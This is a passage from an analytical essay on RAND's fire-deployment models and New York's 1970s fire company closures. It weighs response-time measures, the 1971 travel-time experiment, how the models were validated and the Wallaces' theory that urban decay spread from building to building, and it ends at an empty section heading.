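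In Wolfe's figures for O'Hagan's years in charge, the trend in fire deaths depends on the denominator. Deaths per million residents rose from about 23 to 37, deaths per thousand fires barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.23, and deaths per thousand serious fires fell from 112 to 63. Anyone judging the department by deaths would still have had to choose among these ratios.

Better evidence came slowly. The firefighters' union IAFF (2011) wrote that the fire service still could not measure scientifically how response times, crew sizes and other features of deployment affected results. A study of 2,142 incidents in Dallas found that injuries were less likely where more engines were stationed within two miles, according to Medical Xpress (2019). However, only 60 of the incidents involved injuries or deaths, and places with many engines nearby differ from others in more than fire protection. British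 planners have had a more direct tool. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *2012 updates to the Fire Service Emergency Cover toolkit* (2013) covers the relationship between response time and fatality rates, which differs by type of building. Planners can use such rates to make a rough estimate of the missing third term.

### The Wallaces' objection and RAND's reply

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace argued in *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models* (*Management Science*, 1980) that the analysts should have started from recorded harm. They were responding to an article by Jan Chaiken of the RAND team about passing the models on to other cities. In a passage that Thomson quotes, the Wallaces questioned the use of calculated travel time as the main criterion. They wanted data on deaths, injuries and property damage, and on each company's workload and how often it was available.

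Chaiken and colleagues replied in the same issue with *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, complaining that the Wallaces were repeating allegations they had been making for more than three years and that Chaiken's article barely mentioned New York. Wolfe cites the exchange to show that the Wallaces had projected 340 fire deaths for 1976, when the actual number was 289. That overestimate of about 18 percent is a reason to distrust the Wallaces' forecasts, but not a reason to prefer travel time as a measure.

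The Wallaces' proposal was weakest for individual firehouses, where deaths and serious injuries were too few to guide a choice. But records of those deaths and injuries across a large region and several years could show where fires did the most harm, which a planner needs to know before deciding where a delay is tolerable.

Their point about availability was stronger. Companies were out on calls every day, so the department had plenty of data, and a closure immediately made the neighboring companies busier. RAND's analysts had accounted for busy companies in their travel-time formula and simulation, so the objection applies less to RAND's research than to the simpler figures the department used to choose which companies to close.

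Looking back in 2004, Green and Kolesar wrote that left-leaning critics, including the Wallaces, had portrayed the researchers as "cold-blooded Dr. Strangeloves." They were objecting to the critics' tone, which did not adequately answer the question about measuring response time instead of lives and homes.

### What an average leaves out

An average can look acceptable while a large share of fires get a slow response. Thomson examined more than 21,000 serious building fires in New York between 2002 and 2010. The average response time was 4 minutes and 1 second, but the response took longer than four minutes at 46 percent of the fires, and eleven minutes or more at 40 fires. The National Fire Protection Association, which writes standards for American fire departments, asks for an engine to arrive within four minutes of travel at 90 percent of incidents. If Thomson's times include the time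 crews took to leave the firehouse, the city did somewhat better against that standard than these figures suggest.

In Thomson's Staten Island example, the department reported an average travel time of 3 minutes and 38 seconds for Engine 161. Thomson found that the wait was more than four minutes for 63 percent of serious fires in the whole city council district, and more than fourteen minutes for one. The district includes more than the blocks nearest Engine 161, so part of the gap may come from comparing different places.

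Some cities also report the 90th percentile, the time within which the department reaches nine incidents in ten. Toronto's average in 2011 was 4 minutes and 52 seconds, and its 90th percentile was 6 minutes and 47 seconds (City of Toronto, 2012). A closure that affects only a few remote streets may not noticeably change either figure.

The first company's arrival is also only part of the response. A tenement fire needs at least one ladder company and usually several engines. The New York City Independent Budget Office reports that about five units respond to each fire in the city. RAND could estimate the later arrivals with the square-root law, but an average for the first engine alone leaves them out. *Smoke Alarm Response Time* (Clare, Jennings and Garis, 2018) compared the damage from 868 home fires in Surrey, British Columbia, with the arrival times of both the first and the last unit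 in the initial force.

Average response time also depends on which incidents are included. In 1970, New York had 48,699 rubbish fires and 32,342 fires in homes. Deaths per fire were about forty times as high in homes as in the category that includes rubbish fires. If planners average over all fires, a fast response to a rubbish fire offsets a slow response to an apartment fire. RAND's analysts avoided this in their method for deciding which companies to send to a new alarm, described in *An Algorithm for the Initial Dispatch of Fire Companies*, by measuring performance only by response times to serious fires.

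Critics of the closures sometimes made the same mistake with a different measure. Flood judged companies by their number of "workers," the department's term for runs on which a company worked at an actual fire of any size. Wolfe objects that a trash fire and a fire that needs many companies each count as one worker. She is right, and the same objection applies to any response-time average that gives the two fires equal weight.

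### Short response times in districts with many fires

Cities tend to put more fire companies where there are more fires. In Yonkers, Walker found more companies in the areas with more alarms and took this as a sign that the locations might be satisfactory. Suppose two districts have the same area and the same kind of buildings, but one has eight times as many fires. If companies are normally free, the square-root law implies that the city gets the shortest total travel distance by giving the busier district four times as many companies. The average trip there will then be half as long as in the other district.

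In that case, the busier district has short trips because its companies are sited efficiently, yet a planner looking for unusually short trips would still pick that district for a cut. Sorting the city into hazard regions reduces this problem only if the number of fires is similar throughout each type of region.

Mayor Michael Bloomberg's administration used the same reasoning when it closed six companies in 2003. According to Gotham Gazette, the department predicted that response times would stay below the city average in every affected community except the one served by Engine 261. The prediction did not account for whether those communities had more fires than the rest of the city and therefore needed faster responses.

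In May 2011, the department listed twenty more companies for possible closure, to save $55 million. Thomson reports that it used three criteria:

- average response times for the first and second companies to arrive
- the number of workers in occupied buildings for each company
- the number of runs, including medical calls

The second criterion gave food burning on a stove the same weight as a serious fire. The department did not say whether the response times covered all incidents or only building fires, which makes a large difference today. According to the Independent Budget Office, fires were only about 8 percent of the incidents firefighters responded to in 2013, while medical emergencies were about 45 percent.

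Thomson found that 21 of these 26 closures and proposed closures were in or beside the areas of highest demand. Thomson also found that census tracts with more than nine serious fires in the period had a poverty rate of 22 percent, compared with 14 percent in other tracts. The high-fire tracts had nearly twice as many people, which explains part of their higher fire count, but they still had almost twice as many serious fires per resident.

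Thomson's figure of 21 out of 26 is weaker evidence than it appears. It includes companies next to a high-demand area as well as those inside one, and she does not say what share of all the city's companies would meet the same test. If companies are concentrated where fires are common, a random list would also contain many in or next to high-demand areas. Short response times may explain many of the choices on the 2011 list, but clearly not all of them. In her table, twelve of the twenty companies on the list were in council districts where the average response to serious fires was faster than the citywide average of 4 minutes and 1 second. The other eight were in slower districts, including one in Queens where the response to 73 percent of serious fires took more than four minutes.

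Thomson would have the department protect companies first where incidents occur, and then where response times are long. This would stop a good response time from counting against a busy district, but it could leave a quiet, remote district with very slow service. In 2011, the office of the New York City Public Advocate, Bill de Blasio, calculated that response times would lengthen by nearly a minute or more at eight of the twenty locations.

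### The measures New York reports

The city now publishes measures that are closer to harm. The *Indicator Definitions* for the fiscal year 2024 Mayor's Management Report include civilian fire deaths, in total and per 100,000 residents. The report also gives the number of fires in residential buildings and the number of building fires per 100,000 people. For life-threatening medical emergencies, the fire department reports an "end-to-end" average response time that combines ambulances and fire companies. In the same year's report, the city acknowledges that serious fires and fire deaths have historically fallen disproportionately on low-income neighborhoods and communities of color.

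The most useful of these measures for judging a closure may be the percentage of serious fires that go to a second alarm, when the chief at the scene calls for many more companies. Second-alarm fires are more common than deaths, so chance affects their numbers less, and they reflect what happens after the first crews arrive. But the percentage also depends on how readily chiefs call for help. A citywide figure would dilute the effect of losing one company, so a planner would need the percentage for the neighborhood around the firehouse, over several years.

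## Collecting the data and testing the model against real fires

For their formulas, RAND's analysts needed to know how many alarms each part of the city had, how long each alarm kept fire companies busy, and how fast the crews traveled. The Fire Department had recorded its alarms for years but had never timed its crews' trips.

The alarm records were five years of punch cards, which Green and Kolesar recall took months to clean. Wolfe writes that RAND had the fire companies' daily journals as well as data on every alarm since 1962. The analysts and the department had to run an experiment to measure travel speeds.

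### The timing experiment of 1971

In the summer of 1971, crews from 15 units timed their own runs. Thirteen were ladder companies, with eight in Manhattan, two in Brooklyn, two in Queens and one in the Bronx. The other two were battalion chiefs' cars, one in Manhattan and one in the Bronx. Each crew had a stopwatch and an odometer that read tenths of a mile and filled in a short form for every run that began at its firehouse.

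Kolesar, Walker and Jack Hausner describe the results in *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*. They had more than 2,000 runs. They threw out any with an average speed above 60 miles an hour, and checked runs to the same alarm box if the recorded distances differed by more than a quarter of a mile. This editing removed less than 5 percent of the data.

The ladder companies' 1,772 runs averaged 18.3 miles an hour. A half-mile run took 2 minutes 5 seconds on average and a one-mile run took 3 minutes 4 seconds, so doubling the distance increased the travel time by only about half. The curve that best fitted all the ladder runs, with T in minutes and D in miles, was T = 2.88√D up to 0.88 miles and T = 1.35 + 1.53D beyond that. At half a mile and at one mile, it gives times about half a minute longer than Walker's averages for several cities. The curve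 is least certain for remote districts, because only 68 of the runs covered two miles or more.

The analysts also compared speeds at different times of day:

| Time of day | Average speed (mph) | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime, outside rush hours | 18.2 | 904 |
| Night, 8 p.m. to 5 a.m. | 18.6 | 742 |
| Morning rush, 8 to 9 a.m. | 14.3 | 27 |
| Evening rush, 4:30 to 5:30 p.m. | 18.2 | 99 |

Both RAND and the department had expected rush hour to matter more. The largest drop in speed they found, about 20 percent in the morning, is based on only 27 runs, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 10 percent to a third. Trip length also complicates the comparison because short trips are slow at any hour, with half-mile runs averaging about 14 miles an hour over the whole day. If the 27 morning runs happened to be short, traffic may have had little to do with the drop. But the crews did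 not record dates, so the figures mix weekend and weekday mornings, which would hide part of any real rush-hour effect.

Wolfe quotes Flood as writing that RAND found "traffic played no role in response time." That slightly overstates the view of the analysts, who called the effects of traffic and time of day minor in their summary. A 20 percent drop in speed adds about half a minute to a half-mile run, far more than the 3 to 10 seconds a closure added in the example of districts A and B. But the slowdown is almost the same with or without a closure, so the analysts could reasonably ignore it when comparing plans.

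### Criticisms of the experiment

Gizmodo's *How Bad Data Caused the Fires That Leveled The Bronx*, a short article about a podcast interview with Flood, blames "a perfect storm of bad data." The experiment did have flaws, and the researchers admitted several of them. But a flaw could distort the choice of closures only if it affected busy districts differently from quiet ones. An error that made every trip in the city look 10 percent too fast, for example, would not have changed how the regions compared.

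No engine companies took part, because no engine had an odometer that showed tenths of a mile. Kolesar, Walker and Hausner warned that engines may be slightly faster than ladder trucks, because they are generally smaller and get through traffic and narrow streets more easily. If so, ladder data would overstate engine travel times, especially in crowded districts. Those districts would then look a little worse served than they were, which if anything protected them from cuts.

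Flood also objected that the sample included so many companies from Manhattan and so few from the Bronx. Wolfe replies that the Bronx had its own simulation model, but a simulation cannot replace timing real Bronx crews. A better reply is that the companies in the sample took similar times to cover a given distance, whichever borough they were in. If Manhattan's traffic slowed its crews, the combined curve would again overstate travel times in the Bronx.

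The organizers left out the busiest companies because filling in a form for every run would have burdened them too much. This omission could have biased the curve in either direction. Exhausted crews may have been slower, in which case the curve made busy districts look better served than they were. But those crews also had the most practice on their routes, so they may have been faster.

The crews timed only runs from the firehouse, because it was hard to record an accurate time, distance and starting point for a crew that was already out. In a busy district, crews are often already out when they get the next alarm. A crew that is already moving covers a given distance faster than one starting from rest, so the curve probably overstates its travel time. The crew could also be closer to the alarm than its firehouse is, or farther away, and the experiment did not measure which was more common.

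The stopwatch times also excluded the wait before a dispatcher sent anyone. On peak evenings this was often five minutes or more, more than twice the average time for a half-mile trip. RAND studied the dispatching delays separately, but a comparison based only on travel times would make busy districts look much better served than they were.

Some crews did not want to be timed. The firefighters' union resisted the experiment at first, and Green and Kolesar recall that some stopwatches hit firehouse walls or "mysteriously dropped off the fire trucks." Flood wrote that firefighters lied about their times. Wolfe answers that RAND eliminated faulty times, but the checks the analysts describe would catch only the crudest errors. A crew that took two minutes to drive half a mile could have written down 45 seconds, an average of 40 miles an hour, and passed the checks. Leaving the officer's name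 off the forms to encourage cooperation also made suspicious entries harder to trace.

If crews lied about their times, those who wanted to look fast would have shortened them, making closures seem safer, while those who wanted the city to add companies would have lengthened them. Because the busiest companies took no part, false times could affect estimates for those companies' districts only through the citywide curve.

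### Engine 82 and Engine 85

RAND's best-known finding about workload was that Engines 82 and 85 were both so busy because the dispatching rules sent Engine 85 to fill out the response to minor alarms.

*Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models* (Ignall, Kolesar and Walker, 1978) shows how strong this effect could be. Its simulation of Bronx alarms used the department's old rule for ladder companies, which was to send the two closest if both were free and otherwise just one. In the South Bronx, when the average ladder company was free 62 percent of the time, 34 percent of alarms drew two ladders. When it was free 88 percent of the time, 76 percent did. A hundred alarms therefore produced 134 ladder runs when companies were scarce and 176 when they were plentiful, a 31 percent increase with no more fires. The rule for engines worked the same way but allowed for three.

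Flood thought Engine 85 was useful, but by his account RAND saw it as "just an extra engine going on useless false-alarm runs" and concluded that second sections were a waste of resources.

Wolfe checked the RAND reports and found that Walker's 1975 account of the two engines doesn't mention false alarms or recommend eliminating second sections. She concludes that RAND never made the argument Flood attributed to it. But she also quotes a 1974 RAND report, co-written by Walker, that describes Engine 85 as primarily "an unneeded second or third engine at trash fires and false alarms." Flood was therefore right that RAND thought many of the extra runs were unnecessary, but RAND's remedy was to change the dispatching rules and keep the second sections, as Wolfe says.

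The mix of alarms in the Bronx gives a rough idea of how useful the extra runs were. Wolfe reproduces the department's figures for 1969:

| Type of alarm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 19,260 | 32% |
| Rubbish fires | 14,435 | 24% |
| Building fires | 10,937 | 18% |
| Other emergencies | 8,218 | 14% |
| Vehicle fires | 3,905 | 7% |
| Other fires | 2,846 | 5% |

If Engine 85's extra runs had the same mix, more than half were to false alarms and rubbish fires, where a second engine was rarely useful. But about 180 of every thousand were to building fires, where a second engine could matter a great deal. Adaptive response was a sensible answer because it aimed to cut the wasted runs and keep the others.

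Wolfe disputes Flood's claim that second sections relieved other companies, pointing out that four other pairs also had unexpected increases in workload in 1969. However, those increases were in the paired companies' own work, while Flood was talking about their neighbors too. Settling this would require counting how often Engine 85 went out because Engine 82 was busy, and how often that saved a trip by an engine from farther away. None of the RAND passages that Wolfe quotes includes such a count.

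In July 1971, the department moved Engine 85 four blocks to Boston Road, where it remained one of the 25 busiest units. By then adaptive response had been reducing unnecessary runs in the South Bronx for more than a year, so the area probably had plenty of real work for another engine.

### Runs, workers and hours

Part of the quarrel over Engine 85 comes from different ways of counting work. Runs include every trip, workers include only trips to actual fires, and hours depend on how long each job lasts. Two invented companies show how far these measures can diverge, assuming that a false alarm takes 10 minutes, a rubbish fire 20 minutes and a building fire 90 minutes:

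| | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 2,000 | 500 |
| Rubbish fires | 1,500 | 300 |
| Building fires | 100 | 600 |
| Total runs | 3,600 | 1,400 |
| Workers | 1,600 | 900 |
| Hours worked | 983 | 1,083 |

Company P looks much busier by runs or by workers, but Company Q spends more hours working and fights six times as many building fires. Hours are the right measure for RAND's travel-time formula because they determine how often a company is free for the next alarm.

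Hours were also the hardest of the three to count. According to Wolfe, Flood himself noted that figures for time worked were scarce and depended on an officer's often faulty memory. Flood also wrote that a company could technically report a false alarm as a worker. Wolfe adds that the department credited runs and workers to the home company even when a visiting crew from a quieter area had helped with the work. This overstated the workload of busy companies' crews and hid some of the work of the crews who relieved them.

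These problems make it hard to interpret Flood's evidence about the loss of second sections. He wrote that Engine 46's workers rose by 40 percent in the year it lost its second section and by 90 percent over the next five years. To judge what that meant for the crew, a reader would need to know how many of the additional workers were building fires and how much the count rose at similar companies that had not lost a section.

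The choice of what to count still makes a large difference. The Independent Budget Office found that fires accounted for about 18 percent of unit responses in 2013, more than double their share of incidents, because several companies go to each fire.

### Testing the formulas against a simulation

The team had to check whether the square-root law worked in a real city. Experimenting with the number of companies on duty was too dangerous, so they used the computer simulation. Each run cost $10 to $100, and they wanted to know whether the much cheaper formula could safely replace the simulation.

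The team ran the simulation seven times for the Bronx, each time with about 3,500 alarms spread over 358 locations in the pattern of 1968. They varied the alarm rate from 5 to 30 an hour and the number of ladder companies from 12 to 31. They kept the number of engine companies at 37 in every run, so the runs did not directly test the effect of removing an engine company, although all six companies that the city disbanded in November 1972 were engine companies.

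The law fitted very well when the team used the number of companies free at the moment of each alarm. In a typical run, average distance in the South Bronx was inversely proportional to the number of free companies raised to the power 0.501, close to the 0.5 predicted by the law.

But planners had to work with the average number of free companies over a long period, and the square-root law fit those averages less closely. For ladder companies in the South Bronx, the best-fitting power was 0.622, rather than the law's 0.5. Ignall and colleagues considered this close enough to confirm the law, but the difference is not trivial. If four ladder companies are free on average, losing one raises the average distance by 15 percent under the square-root law and by 20 percent under the fitted curve.

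They also explained why the law cannot hold exactly for long-run averages. Having few companies free lengthens trips more than having many free shortens them. If a district has two free companies half the time and eight the other half, an average of five, its average trip will be 19 percent longer than if five were always free. The number of free companies varies because companies go out on calls, so the formula is most likely to understate the effect of a closure in a busy district.

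The team's shortcut for predicting what share of alarms would draw two ladders had a similar weakness. They squared the fraction of time that the average ladder company was free. The result was within one percentage point of the simulation in six of seven test runs for the North Bronx, but 5 to 12 points too high in all seven for the South Bronx. The shortcut assumes that companies are busy independently of one another, but in a busy district a fire that occupies one company often occupies its neighbors too.

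Estimates of company availability mattered for the closures. Homer Bishop, the chief who worked with RAND, testified in 1974 about how the department measured response distance. According to Wolfe, the department weighted the average distance by the availability of the company due to arrive first and the ladder due to arrive second. RAND also had a separate formula, developed by Chaiken, for the number of busy companies. The city was using it for planning before anyone compared it with the simulation. Ignall and colleagues then found that the formula and the simulation matched very closely in 24 sets of simulated data. But they had also taken the formula's inputs from the simulation, so the match did not show that either the formula or the simulation predicted the real number of busy companies.

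### The argument over validation

In a passage that Thomson quotes, the Wallaces complained that RAND had validated its models "only by comparison with a simulation model." They also said the models "grossly conflict with firefighting realities." In *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models*, they even questioned the team's professional responsibility and competence. Checking a model against another model built by the same people is circular unless someone has checked the second model against the real world. Ignall and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they assumed someone had already established the simulation's validity. The only test they mention there is for "face" validity, which usually means that people who know the system find the model's behavior plausible.

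The simulation tracked individual companies at real firehouse locations, while the square-root law used only a region's area and its number of free companies. Their estimates broadly agreed, which shows that leaving out the details of the map did little harm to the law's estimates. But comparing the two could not reveal a mistake they shared.

One possible mistake of this kind is ignoring how fires grow. Ignall and colleagues write that the time companies spent at a simulated fire depended partly on travel times and on how many companies the dispatcher sent, but they do not mention fires growing while crews were on their way. If late crews met bigger fires, those fires would tie up more companies for longer, and the next crew would arrive even later. A closure in a busy district would then lengthen trips by more than either model predicted.

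The Wallaces exaggerated when they wrote "only," because the travel-time curve came from real runs. Kolesar and Blum also list empirical measurements and simulation data among their evidence for the square-root law. The prediction of how much farther crews would travel if a busy district lost a company mattered most for the closures, but it had the weakest evidence.

The city could have tested that prediction after November 1972, when it changed the number of companies in several districts. Comparing actual trips before and after the change with the formula's predictions would have put nobody in additional danger. Ignall and colleagues submitted their article more than three years later, but they describe no such comparison.

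### Later tests

Fire departments in Yonkers, Wilmington, Jersey City and Denver ran similar timing experiments, and Green and Kolesar write that other cities have revalidated the curve. Budge, Ingolfsson and Zerom (2010) tested it on records of high-priority ambulance calls in Calgary, Alberta, and found that it described the median travel time well. But unusually slow or fast trips were more common than a standard bell-curve model predicted, even after the researchers adjusted for the lopsided spread of travel times. A planner could therefore trust the curve for a typical trip and still underestimate how often a crew would arrive very late.

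Wolfe writes that GPS data recently confirmed RAND's response-time study, but she names no source. Even if she is right, GPS speed readings would support only the link between distance and time, as the Calgary study does. They would not show how much farther crews travel after a closure.

A department can now check this much more easily by comparing the travel times its dispatch computers logged before and after a company closed. The insurance rating organization ISO has accepted such records as evidence of a department's performance since revising its rating schedule in 2012, according to MTAS.

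## Finding out afterwards whether the closures did harm

People who blame the closures for the destruction of the 1970s usually claim that the closures slowed or weakened firefighting, that weaker firefighting caused more damage and deaths, and that the damage set off the wider loss of housing. Firefighting almost certainly weakened between 1970 and 1976, although smaller crews probably mattered more than closed companies. This likely caused some extra fire damage, but the death figures show no clear effect. The evidence that the closures set off the loss of housing is much weaker, because fires were already spreading before 1972 and other cities burned as well.

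### Fewer companies and smaller crews

Rodrick Wallace (1988) makes a detailed case against the closures in *A Synergism of Plagues*. He counts some 50 firefighting units that the city disbanded or moved away from crowded, high-fire areas between 1972 and 1976, well above the thirty or so closures and moves with known dates, perhaps because he includes special units. He writes that in the same years the city also cut the crews of individual companies by 20 to 25 percent and reduced the usual first response from five companies to four. The department's staff fell from 14,700 in 1970 to 10,200 in 1976.

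These figures suggest that the closures took fewer firefighters off duty than the cuts in crew size did. Closing 7 percent of the companies removes 7 percent of the firefighters on duty if crews stay the same size, while shrinking every crew by a fifth removes 20 percent. The cuts may have been milder in the poorest districts, at least at first. Wolfe cites court testimony from 1974 that 32 companies in poor neighborhoods had crews of six when the rest of the city had five, and that the department had assigned five squads to areas that lost units. The testimony predates the layoffs of July 1975.

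Engine crews also spent longer at fires. According to Wallace, they worked 44,000 hours at building fires in 1972 and 63,000 in 1976, an increase of 43 percent. The number of building fires rose much less, from 47,746 in 1970 to 56,810 in 1976. If the 1972 total was close to the 1970 total, the engine time spent on each fire rose by about a fifth, from 55 minutes to 67. Crews would spend longer at a fire if they arrived late or shorthanded, or if more of the fires were in empty buildings, where nobody inside raises the alarm.

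Wallace built an index of how well crews controlled building fires, using monthly figures from 1968 to 1986. It compares the number of building fires with the number of extra alarms, or calls for reinforcements. A two-alarm fire counts as one extra alarm, a three-alarm fire as two, and so on. The formula is:

index = 0.381 ln(extra alarms) − 0.954 ln(building fires)

A higher index value is supposed to mean that fires got out of control more often. The index fell from 1968 to 1972, when the department was adding companies, and rose some time after it began cutting them.

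But the unequal weights make this hard to interpret. If building fires rise by 10 percent, extra alarms have to rise by 27 percent to keep the index unchanged. And if building fires become less common, the index gets worse even when the same share of them need reinforcements. Building fires fell by 21 percent between 1976 and 1978, which would by itself have raised the index by 0.14, about a third of the range on Wallace's graph. The effect of the cuts should have been easiest to see from mid-1975 to early 1977, but Wallace warns that the index is distorted in those months because the department could not send all the extra companies that fires required.

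Trip times near the closed firehouses, from before and after the closures, would be more direct evidence than any of this, but neither Wallace nor Wolfe gives them. Some trips almost certainly got longer, since a neighborhood that loses a company must sometimes wait for one from farther away. RAND calculated that the typical delay was a matter of seconds, but its formulas may have understated the delay in busy districts.

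### Fires and deaths after 1970

Wolfe takes these figures from the department's annual reports:

| Year | Building fires, whole city | In vacant buildings | Building fires, Bronx | In vacant buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 47,492 | 6,580 | 10,937 | 1,885 |
| 1975 | 54,957 | 11,292 | 13,738 | 4,130 |
| 1976 | 56,810 | 12,959 | 13,996 | 4,613 |
| 1977 | 50,941 | 9,750 | 12,120 | 3,473 |
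| 1978 | 44,670 | 6,194 | 10,054 | 2,127 |

Most of the increase was in vacant buildings. The Bronx had 3,059 more building fires in 1976 than in 1969, and about 2,700 of the additional fires were in buildings that the fire department classed as vacant. Fires in occupied buildings rose by less than 4 percent. The real shift was probably smaller, because the categories changed over the years and the vacant category for 1975 and 1976 included partly vacant buildings in bad condition. The Bronx was also losing residents, so the remaining tenants may have faced a growing risk despite the small rise in occupied-building fires. But the pattern fits a borough where owners were abandoning buildings, and fire companies have little direct influence over that.

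Closing a fire company can make fires worse, though it doesn't start them, and RAND's 1977 study of fire severity suggests that the effect was small. If the first engine had to travel an extra tenth of a mile to each fire in thirty districts with 1,000 building fires a year each, there would be seven or eight more serious fires a year across all thirty, or 150 on the less likely reading of the study. The true figure could be several times higher, because the study covered only the damage done before the first crew arrived. Even then, it would be small compared with the city's increase of 9,318 building fires between 1969 and 1976.

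The death figures do not settle the matter either:

| | 1970 | 1975 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths in fires | 310 | 245 | 289 |
| Building fires | 47,746 | 54,957 | 56,810 |
| Deaths per 1,000 building fires | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Wolfe points out that deaths peaked in 1970, when the uniformed force also peaked, at 14,325, and had fallen by 1975, when the force was down to about 11,500. This comparison starts from the worst year on record, so some improvement was likely whatever the department did. Between 1975 and 1976, deaths rose by 18 percent while building fires rose by only 3 percent. Weaker firefighting may have contributed, since 1976 was the first full year after the layoffs. Chance could also explain much of the increase of 44 deaths, especially because one fire can kill several people.

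She also cites a study that found 5.4 deaths per thousand building fires from 1972 to 1978, down from 6.1 for 1958 to 1971. Fires in vacant buildings rarely killed anyone, and their share of the city's building fires rose from 15 percent in 1970 to 23 percent in 1976. A shift of that size would lower the overall death ratio by almost a tenth even if fires in occupied buildings stayed just as deadly, so it could account for most of the recorded 11 percent fall.

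Wolfe suggests that good management may explain why fewer people died in 1976 than the 340 the Wallaces had forecast. An error in the forecast is at least as likely an explanation.

### The theory of contagious decay

Closures that only made existing fires somewhat worse could not have destroyed whole neighborhoods, but the Wallaces argue that fires and decay are contagious. They set out this theory in a 1977 pamphlet, *Studies on the Collapse of Fire Service in New York City 1972–1976*, and returned to the subject in *Management Science* in 1980. Chaiken and colleagues complained in their *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that these were old allegations, but that complaint does not answer the theory.

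The theory is that a badly damaged building makes its landlord, and the landlords nearby, less willing to spend money on repairs, and some abandon their buildings. The tenants who lose their homes crowd into other cheap apartments in the area, where more people now cook, smoke, produce trash and use old wiring. This leads to more fires, and the empty buildings can burn too. Wallace compares good fire protection to an immunization program because it keeps most fires too small to start this process.

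Evidence from outside New York supports part of this theory. Wallace quotes the geographer Michael Dear, who found in Philadelphia in 1976 that abandoned houses first appeared in small, scattered groups, which then filled in. Dear called this "essentially a contagious sequence." John Odland and his colleagues reported something similar in Indianapolis.

Wallace's mathematical version borrows from models of infectious disease. It divides the housing in an area into sound buildings, X, and decayed buildings, Y. The number of decayed buildings changes at this rate:

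dY/dt = αp + βXY − RY

Here p is the number of people in overcrowded, badly kept housing, and α is the rate at which overcrowding ruins buildings. The middle term represents contagion, and β measures how readily decay spreads from one building to a sound one nearby. R is the rate at which owners repair decayed buildings.

A fairly small change can tip an area from recovery into collapse. Leaving overcrowding aside, if each decayed building causes 0.09 others to decay each year and owners repair 10 percent of the decayed buildings, decay dies out because repairs outpace it. If larger fires raise the 0.09 to 0.12 and make repairs harder, so that owners fix only 8 percent, decay grows until it affects a third of all the buildings.

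One of Wolfe's main objections is that the twelve second sections at the center of Flood's argument were less than 4 percent of the city's 375 engine and ladder companies. This objection is strong if harm rises in proportion to the number of companies lost, but much weaker if some neighborhoods were close to a tipping point, especially as seven of the twelve were in the Bronx. But a landlord who stopped making repairs, a bank that refused loans or an insurance policy that made a fire profitable could also have tipped a neighborhood that close to collapse. The model is consistent with closures being the trigger, but it is not evidence that they were.

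RAND's models could not have represented contagion, because they took the alarm rate as given and so did not allow slower trips to cause more alarms. In the earlier example of a district with eight engines and six alarms an hour, five engines are free on average. Closing one company leaves four free and lengthens the average trip by 12 percent. If the closure also led, over time, to eight alarms an hour, only three engines would be free and trips would be 29 percent longer than at the start. RAND's analysts would have seen only the 12 percent increase. Using a fixed alarm rate is reasonable for next month's plan, but not for a permanent closure if the Wallaces are right.

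### The evidence for contagion in New York

Wallace mapped the hours that Bronx engine companies spent at fires in occupied buildings. Up to 1977 this work was concentrated in the South-Central Bronx. By 1983 it had spread into the northwest of the borough, and overcrowding in housing had moved in the same direction. According to Wallace, in one area after another, housing deteriorated, occupied buildings burned, and then owners abandoned them and the empty buildings burned too.

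Overcrowding and fire were closely linked before the later cuts. In 1972 engine work across Bronx planning districts had a 0.93 correlation with the share of badly overcrowded homes, those with more than 1.51 people per room. By 1974 engine work had leveled off in the most crowded districts. Wallace takes this as a sign that the department could no longer meet the demand.

He also used school transfers to track people who moved. Between 1972 and 1978, more pupils transferred out of the Bronx school districts where engines had spent more time at fires in occupied buildings. The correlation was 0.86, but the Bronx had only six school districts, so one unusual district could change the result a lot. The correlation also cannot show whether fires drove families out or whether landlords abandoning their buildings caused both.

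Wallace and Wallace (1983), in *Urban Fire as an Unstabilized Parasite*, studied an outbreak of fires in Bushwick, Brooklyn, from 1976 to 1978. They found that the fires were patchy in place and time, much like a parasite infestation. They also identified a "life cycle" of fire and concluded that the city would need to combine several remedies, with better fire service as a key part. The outbreak continued while building fires were falling across the city as a whole, as one would expect if the trouble was moving from place to place. But Wallace and Wallace start from the premise that the service cuts "are known to have initiated" the epidemic, so their study does not test whether the cuts did so.

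Neighboring blocks also tend to have buildings of the same age, similar landlords and the same trouble getting loans. Decay could appear in one block after another for those reasons, without spreading between them. Dear found that early abandonments later became the centers of larger groups of abandoned buildings. That is better evidence of contagion than a patch of decay that moves across a map, but the first buildings abandoned may simply have stood on the worst blocks.

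The timing is a more serious problem for the claim that the closures triggered the fire epidemic. Deborah Wallace, in *Plague on our houses returns*, a letter to a Bronx newspaper, writes that fires "became virulently epidemic in 1968." The department was adding companies that year and did not begin the main round of closures until November 1972. She blames earlier changes in response policy and fire prevention for the start of the epidemic, but the adaptive response pilot did not begin until November 1969. In a 1988 article, her husband writes instead that the new companies stabilized fire damage from 1968 to 1972 and the cuts then let it rise again. That version is easier to defend because it makes the closures one reason an existing crisis got worse.

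Fires declined after 1976, although most of the cuts remained. Rodrick Wallace writes that this was because the most vulnerable housing had already burned. He may be right, since the number of badly overcrowded homes fell between 1970 and 1978. But this reasoning risks treating both a rise and a fall in fires as evidence of the damage done by the cuts.

His 1988 forecast is a better test. He expected another outbreak as overcrowding returned, and he named the northwest Bronx, Crown Heights, Flatbush and Washington Heights among the places at risk. By the Wallaces' own count, the Bronx had about 5,700 building fires a year between 2005 and 2020, roughly two fifths of the 1976 number. Deborah Wallace notes that the city had closed still more companies in the meantime. A dense, poor borough could evidently have fewer companies without burning as it had in the 1970s, although its buildings may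 have been in better condition by then.

The Wallaces still see warning signs. In *Medical Emergencies and Large Fires*, they found that Bronx fires needing at least six engines rose by 24 percent between 2005 and 2020 and were more common in years when fire companies answered more medical calls. They acknowledge that sixteen years gives them few data points. Two things that both increase over the same period will often be correlated even if neither affects the other.

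### Displacement and disease

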